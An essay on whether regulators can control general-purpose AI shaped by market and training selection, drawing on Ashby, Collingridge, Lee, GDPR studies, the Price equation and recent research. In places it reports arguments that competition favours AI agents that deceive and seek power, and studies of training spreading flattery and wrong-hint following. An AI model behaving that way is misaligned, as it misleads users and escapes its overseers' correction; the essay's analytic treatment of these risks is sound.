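# Can institutions regulate general-purpose AI if they do not control the pressures that shape it?

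## What regulation, control and selection mean here

General-purpose AI is software built around a trained model that can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing code or answering a patient's question. Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out in European Commission guidance, such a model competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies can build it into many of their products. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable of these models. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a hospital that uses one to transcribe consultations or a bank that uses one to answer customers. Regulators are mostly public agencies, though an industry body or an insurer can do some of the same work.

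According to Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5*, most of the EU's rules on general-purpose models bind their providers, such as OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT, while deployers have no specific duties in relation to the models themselves. People disagree about whether providers are the right target. Some argue that nobody steers this technology because companies copy, buy and deploy whatever does well under competition, so rules aimed at designers miss the cause. Others argue that AI systems are tools, and that the people who select and run them can answer for what the systems do. They disagree partly because both sides use the words "regulation", "control" and "selection" loosely.

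### Regulation as a feedback loop

To regulate something, in the broad engineering sense, is to keep an outcome within chosen limits by measuring it and acting on its causes. Public law is one way of doing that. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a heated water bath that should stay between 36 and 37°C. Cold draughts blow across it, and people add cold water or drop cold objects in. A thermostat keeps the water within the range by measuring its temperature and switching the heater on or off.

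Colin Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, reduces every system of control to three parts: a goal, a way of monitoring, and an action that corrects departures from the goal. In ordinary public regulation these are a legal rule, an agency that checks compliance, and a sanction. Control also has to be fast enough. In *Places to Intervene in a System* (1999), the systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked twelve points at which people can change how a system behaves, and one of them is the length of delays relative to the rate at which the system changes. Suppose the water in the water bath loses a tenth of a degree a minute and the thermostat takes a reading every five minutes. The water cools by half a degree between readings, and the heater can make up the loss. If the room turns colder and the water loses half a degree a minute, it drops two and a half degrees between readings, and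 the same thermostat fails.

A drug regulator uses the same loop, but people carry it out. The goal is that medicines on sale do their patients more good than harm. Clinical trials provide measurements before approval, and reports of side effects from doctors and patients provide them afterwards. The agency can refuse a licence, change the label, restrict who may prescribe the drug, or take it off the market. The later reports matter because trials can miss rare harms. If a drug harms one patient in 50,000, there is about a 94% chance that none of 3,000 volunteers given it will be harmed. Whether the agency acts in time depends on how quickly reports come in compared with how quickly prescriptions spread. The agency does not try to weaken drug companies' desire for profit, which is as strong as ever, but makes their right to sell a drug depend on evidence.

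In practice, different bodies often carry out different parts of the loop. Scott writes that in most developed countries, legislatures make the rules, government departments share the monitoring with specialist agencies and private bodies, and courts keep the power to punish. American agencies, which often do all three, are the exception. The loop can break at each handover, and the research Scott draws on found many failures: incomplete monitoring, disagreement over what a rule meant, and patchy enforcement that ended in negotiation more often than in a penalty.

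It is hard to judge a regulator by its results alone. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day and chooses the one whose temperature record shows no trace of the day's draughts. That is the better bath, but a flat record alone could also come from a day without draughts. Similarly, an industry with no accidents may be well regulated, or it may not have faced the conditions that cause them.

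### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby used a game to work out how good a regulator can be. One player, D for disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, R for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. R's goal is the outcome *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by playing β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3. Without the third column, R can still win against 1 and 2, but when D plays 3 the outcome is *b* or *c* whatever R does. In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r/c*. Three disturbances against two responses therefore leave at least two outcomes, and nine against three leave at least three. In logarithms, this becomes V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R), where V(O), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and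 responses.

This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that to hold an outcome steady, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. His own short form, as the Cybernetics Society quotes it, was "only variety can destroy variety". The law is a theorem about tables, so no device can overturn it, but it assumes that the same response never produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. In practice, one response often works against several disturbances, as a tortoise's shell protects against both a bite and a blow. Ashby allowed for such cases. If one response can handle *k* disturbances alike, the minimum number of outcomes falls from *r/c* to *r/ck*. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes this reduction as buffering.

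Ashby's law explains why it matters that the AI is general-purpose. A new drug reaches the regulator with a list of the illnesses it treats, even if doctors also prescribe it for others. A general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products, with uses that no rule-maker wrote down. Suppose there are 4,000 uses, each of which goes wrong in its own way, and the regulator has 40 distinct remedies. By Ashby's law, at least 100 kinds of outcome will remain. If each remedy instead works equally well on 100 uses, because it changes the model before anyone builds it into a product, that minimum falls to one. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would count the real ones, but they illustrate why lawmakers place duties on developers. They hope that one change to a model will reach every product built on it, though that change would then have to suit all of those products.

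### Two kinds of control

Design control is the power to decide a technology's features and effects in advance. Corrective control is the power to notice a bad outcome and counteract it, without having designed the process that produced it. The closest parallel in Ashby is his contrast between a tortoise, whose shell is in place before any blow lands, and a fencer without armour, who watches his opponent closely and parries. The parallel is loose because nobody designed the tortoise. Design control depends on predicting well, while corrective control depends on observing closely and responding quickly.

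Corrective control can work without a full understanding of the system being controlled. Ashby's example is a child who opens a door by working the handle and watching the latch, without seeing the mechanism between them. A regulator could treat an AI model the same way, by varying its inputs, recording its outputs and acting on the record. The owner of the water bath cannot control the draughts, but the bath still works. So the fact that nobody designed something does not show, without further argument, that nobody can regulate it.

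Such an argument may exist, because corrective control has its own limits. It depends on errors that people survive and can learn from. Ashby pointed out that some states of an unknown device occur only once, and one of his examples was a new type of enemy mine that explodes when investigated. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise a similar worry about AI in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that evaluators of increasingly complex systems will have to judge them by outward behaviour, which limits the chance of catching a rare catastrophic failure. They offer no data on how often tests miss such failures, but the drug trial above has the same weakness, and nobody doubts it there. Correction may also come too late, because the technology may be hard to change by the time a harm is plain. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma;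 the other half is that nobody knows the effects early on, when change is easy.

### Selection without intentions

Selection is a process in which some variants leave more copies than others, or last longer, because of their traits. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for it, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls his summary perhaps the most commonly cited:

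1. Variation: individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential success: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

While all three hold, the population changes.

Lewontin deliberately specified no mechanism of inheritance, so culture qualifies as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection also does not require goals. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy strands of RNA, a molecule that has no goals. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers,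 41 minutes would give the ordinary strand ten doublings and the mutant twenty and a half, or roughly 1,450 mutants for each ordinary strand. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. The chemical is what biologists call a selection pressure, something in the surroundings that makes one trait spread faster than another.

AI models can meet the same conditions. They vary because developers train many versions, and deployers add their own instructions or fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower material). They differ in success because customers keep some and drop others. They inherit traits when a developer builds a new version from the last one's data or learned parameters. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that people may modify or fine-tune these models into new ones. Rana and Singh (2026), in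 *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, extend this to persistent material around the model, such as prompts, memories, tools and code, which people or the systems themselves can rewrite. They list benchmarks, user engagement and market performance among the selection pressures.

For example, users might give slightly better ratings to longer answers. If a developer keeps the version with the best ratings, trains the next one from it, and repeats this five times, the answers grow longer, although no model had length as a goal and nobody at the company chose it.

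Researchers disagree about how much follows from Lewontin's three conditions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses them to argue that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, answer that the conditions are a bare minimum, which populations meet to different degrees, and that domestication meets them too. A farmer who breeds docile cattle is running a selection process, and it yields docile cattle. Boudry and Friederich are right, because the conditions imply that some traits will spread but not which ones. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

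His opponents accept a version of that. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems spread and compete in open environments without such control. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but think regulators cannot yet work with it, because nobody has turned it into thresholds that an inspector could measure. Without those thresholds, regulators have a goal but cannot measure whether they are meeting it.

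### Models, developers and governments

Lewontin's conditions apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, including whole populations. For AI, there are three levels of selection to distinguish: models, developers and governments. Selection among models is the case just described. Selection among developers would work through money and imitation. Companies differ in how cautious they are, investors and customers reward some of them, and the rest copy the winners or shrink. A developer that holds a model back for another three months of testing may lose business to one that does not. Governments would compete for investment and military strength, and a state whose rules reduced either might loosen them to match its rivals. Hendrycks makes this claim about both companies and countries, writing that those that resist handing work to AI will lose out to those that go along.

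The biological model of selection fits institutions less well than molecules. A test tube holds an enormous number of RNA strands, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and about 200 governments, and governments seldom die and do not have offspring. Boudry and Friederich count empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection, because these grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. In 1970, Lewontin complained that his colleagues had a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual but almost no direct evidence. He was writing about organisms, but the same caution applies here. A government can respond to pressure from a rival without any selection taking place, because its ministers can read the news and change course within a week.

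Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. Lewontin reports that in the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies, so the mixture persists. By analogy, a feature that wins users for a model could lead to enough lawsuits to ruin the company that sells it. Liability law relies on roughly this effect. Conversely, a safety rule that every developer would gladly accept may fail because governments are competing to attract developers.

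Evidence that selection is at work somewhere, or that nobody designed the result, does not prove that regulation is impossible. A regulator with no design control at any of the three levels might still keep harm within limits if it can set a goal, measure and act in time at the level where the harm starts. We also need to know which kind of control regulation needs and at which level it is missing.

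## The argument that regulation assumes a control people do not have

Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has written software for about forty years. For most of that time he regarded his programs as purely the result of his own decisions. He now calls that belief "digital creationism" and thinks that laws on technology share it. Lee's essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) condenses a case he had made at book length the year before. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

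1. Engineers mostly modify and recombine existing software, and their tools steer what they write. They are sources of mutation more than authors.
2. They produce far more programs than survive. Users, rival products and the wider culture decide which ones spread.
3. The programs that spread are the ones that are good at spreading, whether or not they are good for people.
4. A harmful feature can therefore become common although no engineer or executive wanted the harm.
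5. Rules that constrain only designers and sellers leave the surroundings as they were, so they miss the cause.
6. The surroundings also change in response to each technology, so nobody can steer the process. People can at most nudge it.

Lee draws the first two steps from his own work in software. In FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee*, he describes programmers stitching together code from public websites and libraries and writing only a small part of the whole by hand. Most software then falls out of use, and most of his own sits in backup storage and will never run again. He says Facebook had thousands of rivals that did much the same thing, but it survived because it spread best, helped by people getting addicted to it. On this account, nobody had to decide to make it addictive. This is plausible, but Lee gives no figures and says little about the companies'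 own part in it. A company that measures how long people stay and keeps whichever version holds them longest is doing some of the selecting itself.

Lee borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every builder of fishing boats in Brittany copies an existing boat. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and in that sense "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee takes the passage from Rogers and Ehrlich's *Natural Selection and Cultural Rates of Change* (2008), a study of Polynesian canoes. Its main result was that features that affected how a canoe sailed changed more slowly than its decoration did. This complicates Alain's illustration, because builders still controlled the decoration, which did not affect how the canoe sailed. If AI is similar, developers keep a good deal of control over the parts of a design that the market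 does not test.

Lee also asks who "we" are when people ask whether we control technology. He dismisses the idea that all of humanity could control anything, then lists engineers, investors and politicians without settling on any of them. The question is fair, but a lack of collective control does not rule out control by a particular institution. Eight billion people cannot jointly control the price of bread, but a bakery can still change what it charges. Lee does not address the much narrower question of whether a particular agency can change a particular feature of an AI model.

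He argues that people never had control, so they cannot be losing it. He expects bans on particular technologies to fail under coevolution, in which technology and its users keep changing each other. He also suspects that breaking up monopolies could make things worse by speeding up mutation. He would rather educate users and strengthen laws on libel and hate speech.

### Two older arguments

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He warned that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example, recounted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. People in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but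 could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once the problems were obvious, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* stresses that Collingridge criticised his own dilemma and proposed ways out of it. He gave up on prediction and concentrated on keeping technologies easy to change. He thought a good decision under ignorance was one where "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and costs little to correct. That favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and several technical options instead of one. For example, a country with two hundred small power stations can close a faulty one quickly, but it might have to keep a faulty one running if it had only three giant ones.

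Croy found a problem with this remedy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor the air, so advice to build the most correctable car would have been useless. Correctability is also expensive, and the mistakes it guards against may turn out to be trivial. Croy answers that ignorance is rarely complete, because predictions improve by degrees, and that developers should always keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. This seems right for AI, where it is already clear, without a forecast of the harm, that some options are easier to correct than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it, whereas one that publishes the model's parameters cannot recall the copies.

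Genus and Stirling make a more political criticism, that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it but never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger interests. They add that his small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to need large changes quickly.

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, examined the many versions of the idea that technology has escaped human control. He conceded that the idea sounds bizarre and asked why so many intelligent people had come to hold it. Part of his answer was technological drift, in which many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that nobody anticipated, and nobody can steer their combined effects.

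Winner's best example of people choosing a technology but not its effects comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain the machines and had to sell their animals. A very equal society quickly became unequal.

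Winner recognizes that people might use this kind of story to excuse themselves. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime, and Winner rejects the excuse. He also quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the arms industry, who wrote that "men may be captives, but only of other men". An AI developer that blames competition for a reckless release is making a much milder version of Speer's plea. That plea deserves the same suspicion because, even if the pressure is real, someone still approved the release.

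Collingridge's problem is one of timing, whereas Lee's is one of causation. If regulators in 2004 had received an accurate report on everything social media would do by 2020, Collingridge's dilemma would have disappeared, because they would have had the knowledge while change was still easy. Lee's problem would have remained, because if Facebook's founders had read the report and built a less absorbing product, a rival's more absorbing one would have spread in its place.

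The two do overlap. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge counted competition between firms or states as a further obstacle to control, because it narrows the range of options considered. He also described a loop that would fit in Lee's book. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers respond by using more, so the forecast comes true.

### The timing problem in the EU's AI Act

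The EU's AI Act shows how long it can take to set up control over a technology that is still changing. The table lists the Act's main steps beside OpenAI's models.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | ChatGPT is less than a week old |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal | GPT-4 is nine months old |
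| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o is under three months old |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | GPT-5 appears five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5 is a year old |

The whole process took five years and four months. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no duties for general-purpose models. GPT-3 already existed, so the drafters could have known that such models were possible, but they had little evidence of what millions of people would do with one, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. They added the missing duties during the negotiations, while the text was still fairly easy to change. By the time the Commission could enforce them, GPT-4 was more than three years old and companies had built many products on it and its successors. Developers also have until August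 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

The events that reveal a technology's effects also tend to entrench it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point about technologies in general, arguing that their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and embed them in social and economic life. A hospital that starts using a general-purpose model to summarise patient records produces evidence about errors in the summaries, but it also retrains its staff and rewrites its procedures around the model, so going back gets harder each month.

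Still, the Act should be judged by how quickly the EU can now correct a problem once it detects one, rather than by the five years it took to set up the system. The duties apply to models that nobody had thought of in 2021, so the Commission does not need a new law each time a developer releases one. The Commission can also adjust parts of the Act itself, a flexibility Collingridge would have approved of. For example, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without new legislation. The long delay would return if a harm fell outside the Act's categories, and politics can also slow a correction, as when the EU postponed its duties on high-risk systems.

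AI models may also be less entrenched than cars were. Developers replace them every year or so, and a company that buys access to one can often switch to another with some rewriting and testing. Replacing a road network is much harder. But dependence on AI in general can still become entrenched. Lee says in the podcast that switching off every computer today would cause mass starvation. If AI systems become that necessary, a regulator could still demand changes to a particular model but could no longer credibly threaten to do without AI.

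### What the GDPR changed

Lee uses privacy law as evidence that rules on designers fail. He writes that it has done little to protect privacy and has mainly produced legalese and annoying pop-ups. He cites no measurements, but economists have made some. The obvious test is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

Tracking fell and then largely recovered. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside technology companies, such as advertising networks, each one used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of them for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared. Lee could fairly claim this as support, since tracking was still profitable and websites returned to it. But websites'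 use of advertising companies, the group that regulators watched most closely, stayed lower. Lee's account can explain that only if the regulator is part of the surroundings.

Lee also claims that users will give up their privacy even when someone tells them plainly what will happen to their data. This is true of many users, but not all. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that a company working with online travel sites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the law took effect, but could follow the remaining ones for longer. This is probably because privacy-conscious people had been deleting their cookies, which made each of them look like several new visitors, and now opted out instead.

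Users' choices also depend on how designers present the options. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020) examined consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they derived from European law. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample is small, but the effect is large, and the findings undercut Lee's example. He treats the pop-ups as a result of regulating designers. On this evidence, most designers were breaking the rules and going unpunished, so the pop-ups may be better evidence of weak enforcement than of a mistaken theory of technology.

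The law hit apps and investment much harder. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the law, and they found that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones. They estimated that the law reduced weekly investment deals by 17.6% and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. These are short-run figures, and other changes in both markets may have contributed, but they are evidence that the law had an effect.

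It is less clear how much the law improved privacy, because a vanished app may have collected little data, or a bigger company may have taken over its users. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites were more likely to drop small technology companies than large ones, which temporarily raised market concentration by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. So Lee is wrong that the law had little effect, but partly right that it missed its target. It acted as a strong selection pressure and favoured some traits that lawmakers did not intend, such as being large enough to afford lawyers.

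The GDPR is also a poor example of a law that constrains only designers. It binds any organisation that handles personal data, including a dentist with a list of patients, and gives individuals rights they can use themselves. Even if the GDPR failed, it was already doing some of what Lee recommends.

### From "no designer" to "no control"

Lee shows fairly well that nobody has full design control over software, but he then writes as if nobody had corrective control either. According to Ahlness's (2021) review, *Edward Ashford Lee. The Coevolution*, he compares machines to the plants and animals around us, which people affect but do not control. Farmers and vets might disagree that people lack this control. People did not design insects, for example, yet American regulators slow insects' evolution of resistance to Bt crops, which make their own insecticide, by requiring farmers to grow some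 ordinary plants nearby.

Lee's own examples contain plenty of corrective control. In the podcast he discusses WannaCry, malicious software that spread across the world in 2017 and locked people's files until they paid. Nobody had design control over the internet that carried it, but programmers responded with what Lee likens to antibodies, and he expects people to fight other harmful mutations in the same way. He also likes to say that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker, but a pilot who redirects a ship by nudging it is controlling it.

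The gap in the argument is at step 5, which assumes that rules on designers leave the surroundings unchanged. A penalty on designers is part of the surroundings. Suppose an app comes in two versions, and the more absorbing one earns an extra €2 million a year. A new law fines any company caught shipping that version €5 million a year. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the expected fine is €2.5 million, and the absorbing version becomes the less profitable one. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is only €1 million, and the absorbing version remains more profitable. The figures are invented, but they show that a rule aimed at designers can change what spreads, and that its effect depends largely on enforcement.

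Lee partly accepts this, writing in *The Coevolution* that regulation should nudge technology and culture "through incentives and penalties". A big enough penalty is hard to tell apart from a ban, so his disagreement with ordinary regulators may be smaller than it sounds. Bauer and Latzer (2023) go further and treat the idea of coevolution as useful to regulators. They argue that models of it suit problems in which many actors depend on one another and the outcome is uncertain, such as how to regulate digital platforms.

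Only the warning in step 6 of Lee's case holds up, that conditions change after a rule is made. Websites responded to a rule about consent with pop-ups that steered people into giving it. A regulator who stops monitoring once compliance rises will miss this kind of adaptation. This is a good reason to keep measuring the outcome itself, in this case how much tracking takes place, and to expect to revise the rule, but it is weak evidence that no one can control the outcome.

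### Who does the choosing

Sociologists of technology also object to Lee, but on the grounds that the sea is a bad model for a market. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, studied the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard machine had a huge front wheel and a high seat. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous. Women and older men saw it as likely to throw them over the handlebars, and it was hard to ride in a skirt. Manufacturers tried many designs in response to these groups' different demands. The low "safety" bicycle, with two similar wheels and a chain, took shape between about 1879 and 1898.

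The air-filled tyre shows the role of interpretation. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem, and many people found it ugly. Then bicycles with air tyres began winning races. The racers, who were an important group, came to see the same tyre as a way to go faster, and the argument was soon over.

Like Lee, Pinch and Bijker describe this process as an alternation of variation and selection, but they disagree with him about who selects. The sea does not sink boats for reasons, but buyers and cycling clubs have reasons for their choices, and other people can argue with them, organise them or outvote them. For AI, the groups that select include hospitals and school boards deciding which systems to buy. A law can influence these choices, for example by specifying what a hospital must check before it buys.

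One of Lee's two replies is that the groups change while they are choosing. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, so the preferences that supposedly guide the technology are partly its product. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for three years may judge the next one by how well it flatters. This is a problem for any policy that relies on informed users, including Lee's own proposal to educate them.

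The other reply is that reasonable choices can add up to a result nobody would have chosen, as they did with the snowmobiles. The groups that lose out may also have no voice while the choice is open. Genus and Stirling borrow Winner's later phrase "missing actors" for people who are repeatedly affected by decisions about technology but never get to take part in them. The families who sold their reindeer did not know they were a group with a common interest until it was too late to act on it.

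This is a good answer to Pinch and Bijker, but it does not support the claim that regulation is futile. If the problem is that separate choices add up to a bad result, the usual remedy is to make some of those choices together. A herder who had foreseen everything would probably still have bought a snowmobile once his neighbours had them, because he could not have kept up on skis. But the village could have agreed to limit the use of snowmobiles in the roundup, if it had known in time and been able to enforce the agreement.

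## How selection acts on AI models, and what has been measured

In Alain's story about fishing boats, a bad design disappears only when the boat sinks. An AI model or its traits can be eliminated at several points, most of which a company controls.

Selection first acts on a model during training. The developer has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them using reward signals, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to reward in ChatGPT's models, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. How heavily the developer weights each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

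Developers then choose among versions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Engineers often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into a candidate update. The candidate went through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by staff and an A/B test, in which the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how they use it. The company can decide not to release a version that does badly.

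After release, people and organisations keep the products that suit them. This selects for specific traits less precisely than training does. A hospital that renews a contract, for example, is choosing a whole product, including its price and the supplier's reputation, and may not care much about any single trait.

Later models also descend from earlier ones. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal answers that people or existing models wrote, so a new model can pick up an old model's habits from the answers the old one wrote. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune them and publish the result.

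### The Price equation

A trait can become more common in two ways. Either the models that have more of it gain users, or the models people already use acquire more of it. In 1970 George Price, who worked on natural selection, published an equation that separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait in a model, such as the share of its answers that flatter the user, and z̄ is the average of z across all models in use. w is a model's use in the next round divided by its use now, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the change in one model's z between rounds. E is the average across models, weighted by their current use. The covariance, Cov(w,z), is positive when models with more of the trait tend to have a higher w.

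The equation follows from the definition of an average. A model with a share q of current use will have a share qw/w̄ in the next round, and its trait will then be z + Δz. Multiplying these and adding up over all models gives a new average of E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, turns the first term into (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, and the expression in brackets is the covariance of w and z. The derivation is not specific to biology. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), which gives an equivalent equation, lists applications from the evolution of cooperation to the selection of music loops.

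For AI models, the first term measures selection and the second measures modification, such as retraining or new instructions. Most modification is deliberate, but some is accidental, as when training a model for one task makes it worse at another.

Suppose two models are equally popular. One flatters users in 20% of its answers and the other in 40%, so the average is 30%. Users keep the second model 1.2 times as often as the first. Then w is 1 for the first model and 1.2 for the second, and w̄ is 1.1. The covariance between w and flattery is 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01, and dividing by 1.1 gives 0.009. Average flattery rises from 30% to 30.9% in one round, although neither model has changed.

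Now suppose a regulator requires both developers to retrain their models so that each model's flattery rate falls by 0.9 percentage points. The second term becomes −0.9 points, and the average stays at 30%. Users still like flattery as much as before, just as the draughts in Ashby's example still blow as hard when the thermostat is on. So a regulator may be able to offset a pressure it does not control, provided it can measure the trait and get developers to change it.

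It would have to keep doing so. If nobody retrained the models, average flattery would reach about 37% after ten rounds. It would never pass 40%, because selection can only favour models that already exist, but a developer could raise that limit by adding a third model that flatters more.

A change this small is hard to measure. If the regulator sampled 1,000 answers in each round, the margin of error on the change would be about four percentage points, far more than the 0.9 points it was looking for. It would need around 20,000 answers per round to reduce the margin to 0.9 points. That is affordable if software does the grading, but somebody still has to define flattery well enough for software to detect it.

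The equation also holds whatever happens, so fitting it to data cannot show whether anyone is in control. To show that, we need to know what caused each term.

### Selection inside a training run

Whether training counts as selection is debatable, because it usually adjusts one set of parameters a little at a time, with no population of rival models. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. He uses the Price equation to write natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, in the same form. In both, the change in a trait or parameter is a slope (how much performance improves as the trait or parameter changes) multiplied by a factor that rescales the step, plus terms for bias and noise. In natural selection, that factor is the variation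 in the population.

This result is useful, but it does not show whether anyone controls the selection. Frank presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and it fits both a farmer's breeding programme and a wild population. A training run resembles the breeding programme in that the developer chooses the reward.

The developer may still get traits it did not pick. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats prompt-answer pairs as a population in which each pair's share is the probability that it occurs. Training changes these shares, and a trait that tends to appear in highly rewarded answers becomes more common even if the reward does not depend on it. The paper compares this to the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears.

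Soubki and colleagues' main experiment trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, each training prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D". The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test of 512 questions. For the other models, changing the hint made almost no difference. The change that the Price equation attributed to selection was within 0.033 of the change measured directly, on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint.

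The split makes sense. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by following a hint that is right half the time. "Hitchhiking" is therefore a slightly loose name for this behavior, since following hints itself earned reward. Either way, an inspector would have found the problem by testing the model with wrong hints, but not by reading the reward formula, which was correct.

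A large selection term is not a sign that control is missing, because the same retraining can fall under either term depending on what we count. If we count models, retraining belongs to the second term, modification. In this experiment, Soubki and colleagues count answers instead. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the second term is zero and all of the retraining counts as selection.

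The researchers observed ordinary optimisation with a side effect, which counts as selection only in the sense that their method can account for it that way. They ran each condition three times on a toy task, and they say the method accounts for changes after they happen but does not forecast them. They suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, which would serve the same purpose as the retraining in the flattery example, but they have not tested this.

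### Descent among open models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million of these models and drew family trees from the links developers had logged between them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen children had children of their own. AI models have lineages somewhat like biological ones, in which some branches keep growing and others stop.

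Laufer and colleagues compared related models by their metadata, the short structured text that states a model's licence, languages, task and so on. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two sets of random changes would separate the siblings from each other and only one would separate each sibling from the parent. The siblings must therefore have been changing in the same direction.

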